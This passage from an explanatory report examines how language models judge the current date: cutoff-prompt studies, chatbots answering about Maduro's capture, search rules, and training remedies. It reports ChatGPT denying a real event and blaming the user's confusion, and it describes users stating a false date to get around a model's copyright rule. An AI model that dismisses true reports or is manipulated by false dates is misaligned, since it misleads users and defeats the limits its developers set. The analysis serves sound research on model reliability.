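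| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

The scores for word meanings are less impressive than they look, because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the new prompt moved the model's definition even slightly closer to the old meaning. A prompt that only changed the wording at random would succeed about half the time.

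The low scores for consequences resemble the split between stated year and verb tense. A model can use a date when asked about something that changed, yet fail to update anything that follows from the change. Gao and colleagues suggest that some pretraining text lacks timestamps and that fine-tuning data may contain no prompts of this kind.

The reasoning models' higher scores suggest that working through a problem helps, but a later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the same cutoff instruction and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-4o's success on consequences fell from 56.7% to 28.6%. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud leads a model to recall what really happened, which then decides the answer. Both findings may be right, because developers train reasoning models to keep track of the conditions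 in a problem, whereas GPT-4o received only a short request. The added phrase hardly changed the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model (68.3% and 67.4%).

GPT-4o's starting score of 56.7% is also about four times the 14.4% in the earlier study, although both used the same instruction. Asai and colleagues used only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, and they scored answers in a different multiple-choice format. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well a prompted cutoff works in general, and only comparisons within a study are reliable.

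Asai and colleagues propose having the model state its cutoff in one short sentence before it answers. This raised success on consequences to 77.2% for GPT-4o, and from 51.4% to 65.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. On a further test of 900 historical events, the highest score came from having Llama state its cutoff and then recall some relevant facts with their years. It scored 89.5%, compared with 72.0% for the plain instruction. In that test, the model must say whether an event has ever happened, and the cutoff is never later than the event, so the right answer is always "No" and a prompt that made the model deny everything would score 100%.

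The same trick might help in the other direction. Before advising the bookkeeper, her model could write that it is June 2026 and that its knowledge ends in late 2024. Apparently nobody has tested this. It would add one sentence to each reply and could help a model apply a date it already has, but it can't supply information about events after the model's knowledge ends.

### Search and the capture of Maduro

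On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired magazine asked the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about the capture shortly before 9 am New York time. It also asked Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers.

Claude and Gemini answered correctly. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. According to the article, which Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT blamed the user's "confusion" on things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity rejected the question's premise and said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

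Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the right answer because ChatGPT searched the web this time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search and calls the failure a product defect.

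The Tow Center has the better explanation of why the chatbots differed. Nobody could have trained a model on the raid by that morning, so every model in Wired's test had a cutoff before it, and an old cutoff can't explain why Claude was right and ChatGPT was wrong. The cutoff does explain what ChatGPT would answer without searching, and Wired's warning is sensible advice for anyone using a model without a search tool.

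The center's repeat test is weaker evidence about the cause because it consists of one question, asked two days later, when far more had been written about the raid. Marcus, a critic of language models, got a correct answer from ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Wired's question and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem. Neither result shows whether the same question, asked again at the same moment, would sometimes have triggered a search.

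The companies don't disclose how they decide when to search. CJR explains that searching is expensive and slows the reply, so automated systems use signals in the prompt and its context to make that choice. These systems can make mistakes. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

To deny the capture, as ChatGPT did, a model has to treat its old knowledge as current. The cutoff and the missing search don't explain the denial, because a well-informed person whose news stopped in September 2024 would say they didn't know, on learning that it was January 2026. A model can make this mistake even when it searches. Republic World (2026) tested several chatbots soon after the raid and found that ChatGPT drew on news reports of the capture but presented them as speculative and rejected the premise, while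 Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. Kaufman saw Gemini 3 do something similar with its own search results.

### When a model should search

A sound rule compares the cost of searching with the risk that the remembered answer is out of date. Suppose a fact changes *r* times a year on average, at random moments, and the model's knowledge of it is *t* years old. Then

*P*(fact has changed) = 1 − exp(−*r* × *t*),

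and the model should search when

*P*(fact has changed) × cost of an outdated answer > cost of searching.

In the table, an outdated answer counts as 20 times as bad as a search, so searching is worthwhile once the chance that the answer has changed exceeds 5%. The model's knowledge is 19 months old, the average from the bookkeeper's example. The rate for AI models is six releases a year, the rate her model would estimate from its training text, and the other rates are invented.

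| Fact | Changes per year | Chance of a change in 19 months | Age at which searching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital | 0.001 | 0.2% | 51 years |
| A country's leader | 0.2 | 27% | 3 months |
| The price of a software subscription | 1 | 79% | 19 days |
| A company's newest AI model | 6 | over 99.9% | 3 days |

The rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its memory. A model can be certain who led Venezuela in September 2024 and still have no information about January 2026. At the rate in the table, a country has a 23% chance of changing leaders in those 16 months, which is enough to justify a search. The question is another reason to search, since people seldom ask whether a president has been captured unless they have seen a report of it.

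*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (Leaked System Prompts, 2026), an unofficial copy of the model's prompt, contains a similar rule. The model must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and its confidence is "not an excuse to skip search". The prompt's examples include prices, laws, who holds an office and what is newest in a category.

The rule fails if the model has the wrong date. A model that treats its cutoff as the present sets *t* to zero, so the calculated chance of a change is zero for every fact and the rule never triggers a search. The prompt should therefore include the date even when the model has a search tool.

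A developer can also push a model to search too much. Anthropic warns that instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" make its recent models overuse tools, and advises saying when a tool would help. Such an instruction can also miss the questions that most need a search, because the model may not doubt its answers to them. It is better for the instruction to name the kinds of fact that change.

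Search is also the only one of these remedies that can supply news from after training without someone writing it into a prompt, so it does the most to correct a model's beliefs about AI. Before the bookkeeper's model recommended a product, a search could show that Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search would reveal much less about the model itself, because a developer's page can give its price and its scores on public tests, but not its success rate on her firm's contracts.

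### Training a model to use the date it is given

Prompts and search both depend on the model accepting what it reads, and fine-tuning can teach it to do so. A developer would put a different date in the system prompt of each training example, from the month of release to several years later, and write replies that fit the date. If the prompt is dated March 2028 and the user asks about a tax threshold, the model gives the 2024 figure, says the threshold has probably changed several times since, and searches for the current one if it can. Some examples would have no date, and their replies would give a range of likely years.

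The dates in the examples need to vary because a model can learn a date as a fact, as van Adrichem and colleagues' models did. Varied dates should strengthen the model's habit of reading the date without teaching it a particular year. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a large assistant, and the fine-tuning experiments so far give little reason to expect the model's verb tenses to change to match the date.

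Training a model on replies that accept later evidence has better support. In Google DeepMind's experiment, replacing Gemini's responses to prompts that involved dates removed the disbelief, but deleting those prompts did not. A developer who finds replies that express this disbelief in its training data should therefore rewrite them rather than only filter them out.

#### Documents about the model's own situation

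A developer could also write documents describing the model before it is finished. For the bookkeeper's model, these might explain that its training text ends in November 2024, that the company plans to release it in spring 2025, and that people will probably use it until 2026 or later and show it files newer than anything it has read. The model would then start with roughly the right estimate of the date, based on its developer's plans rather than the history of other models.

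No published experiment appears to have tested documents of this kind, but related ones suggest how to write them. Berglund and colleagues' models learned to act on descriptions only when the wording varied widely. Tice and colleagues changed models' behavior by adding documents about AI that made up about 1% of the pretraining text.

In the study of first-person reactions by Wu and colleagues, the trained belief spread about twice as far in Llama 3.1 8B when the training sentences were the model's own replies as when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The belief also spread further with replies in the other two models in this comparison. A developer who wants a model to know its situation should therefore probably train it on replies in which the assistant acts on that knowledge, as well as on documents describing the situation.

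The study also gives a reason to instill such beliefs through training rather than a prompt. When Wu and colleagues described a persona with the belief in the prompt, the models chose matching replies mostly because the replies' wording resembled the description. After the researchers controlled for this similarity, the prompt had almost no effect, while the effect of training remained. The trained belief also persisted when they gave the model another role.

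Mixing in replies based on a second belief weakened the effect. Old chatbot refusals in a developer's training data might likewise weaken the effect of examples that correctly describe a new model's abilities. But these beliefs were all about worth, being loved and competence, and a fact such as a release date may spread differently.

Training a model's view of itself can also change its view of others. In this study, the model's judgements about a person who never appeared in the training text shifted about as much as its judgements about itself. If beliefs about ability behave the same way, teaching a model that it is capable might also lead it to rate other AI systems as more capable. That could help a model whose beliefs about AI date from 2024, but nothing inherent limits the correction, so the model could end up overestimating those systems.

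Plans can also change after training ends. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, which no document written during training could have mentioned. These documents are best for things that will stay roughly true, such as that most conversations will happen months or years after the training text was written.

#### Text stamped with its date

The most expensive remedy changes pretraining itself. The developer attaches a date to each document, so that training lowers the average of

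−log *P*(next token | date, preceding text; *θ*).

With the date, the model can learn which ending of a sentence such as "The chancellor of Germany is" belongs to which year, rather than having to spread its probability over several correct endings. This might reduce the blending of old and revised figures that Crane and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's economic statistics.

In 2022, Dhingra and colleagues trained a model on text joined to its timestamp. They reported better recall of facts from the training period and better-calibrated predictions about facts from later periods. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) lists this work among several attempts to add information about time during pretraining. In others, models learned to predict a document's date or fill in time expressions that researchers had hidden.

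In *TiMoE*, a more recent design, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) divided text from 2013 to 2024 into two-year slices and pretrained a separate small model, called an expert, on each. When a question comes with a date, the system combines the predictions of only those experts whose slices end by that date. For a question from June 2020, the system leaves out the 2019–2020 expert, so its newest information is from December 2018.

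The best version cut errors based on future knowledge by up to 15% and matched or exceeded the best single expert on a set of standard tasks. The date rule guarantees that no expert was trained on text later than the question, but some errors remain, perhaps because a model choosing among several answers can still pick one from the future by chance.

These methods organise older text by date, which only partly helps with the present. The newest stamp in the training text for the bookkeeper's model would be November 2024. If her supplier entered June 2026, the model would have to extrapolate from how text changed between earlier years. Any date after 2024 switches on all of the two-year experts. Correct stamps are also hard to get, because a page that a developer downloads in 2023 may be a copy of something written in 2019.

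### The cost of overcorrecting

A model that accepts any date is easy to mislead. If it were trained never to question a late date, it would approve an invoice dated 2062 for a bookkeeper who wants errors found. Someone could also use a false date to get around a rule. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 reproduce works first published before 1929, but tells it to rely on what it knows of a work's date rather than on what the user claims. A user could try a similar trick by claiming that the year is 2090 and the copyright has expired.

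A model can avoid both mistakes by considering how plausible the date is. Suppose that 2% of the dates users state are false, and that a false one is equally likely to be any month in a ten-year span. The bookkeeper's model, before anyone states a date, gives June 2026 a probability of about 7%. If a user then states that it is June 2026, the odds that this is true are

(0.07 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 1/120) ≈ 400 to 1.

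If the user states June 2029, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.01%, the odds that the date is correct are about 0.6 to 1, a probability of 37%, and the model should check it. If the user states June 2023, the model should reject it, because its training text runs to November 2024. A model whose training examples always contained correct dates might accept any date a user states, so a developer should include some wrong dates.

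Whether the model should accept a user's date also depends on the stakes. If the bookkeeper asks how many days remain until 30 June, the model can use the date she gives without checking it. If a date would allow something that the model otherwise refuses to do, the date should come from the system prompt or a trusted tool.

The same trade-off applies to documents. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt makes a claim that contradicts real-world facts, such as that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends declaring the supplied text the only source of truth for the session. That might have stopped Gemini from treating Blair's newsletter as fiction. But if the bookkeeper's supplier used the same instruction, a forged notice with a false tax threshold would also count as true.

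A better instruction would treat the date separately from claims about recent events. A model can accept that it is 2026, and that it therefore can't judge recent news from memory, without believing any particular report. It can then check important news against a second source. Anthropic's rule of neither confirming nor denying claims about events after the training cutoff comes close to this, as long as the model searches when it can.

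### Which remedy helps with which belief

| Remedy | The date | The model itself | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Corrects the stated year, but not all behaviour that depends on it | Gives the name and tools, but not how well the model works | Names a few new models and soon goes out of date |
| Search | Finds recent pages, if the model searches and believes them | Finds public facts such as price | Strongest remedy |
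| Fine-tuning on varied dates and accepting replies | Best evidence against date disbelief | Teaches the name if the wording varies | Can teach a model to expect newer systems, but not which ones |
| Documents about the model | Could give a realistic starting estimate (untested) | Can describe plans, but not measured abilities | Can mention that successors are likely |
| Date-stamped pretraining | Separates old facts from newer ones, but can't supply today's date | Little effect expected | Separates old records from newer ones, up to the cutoff |
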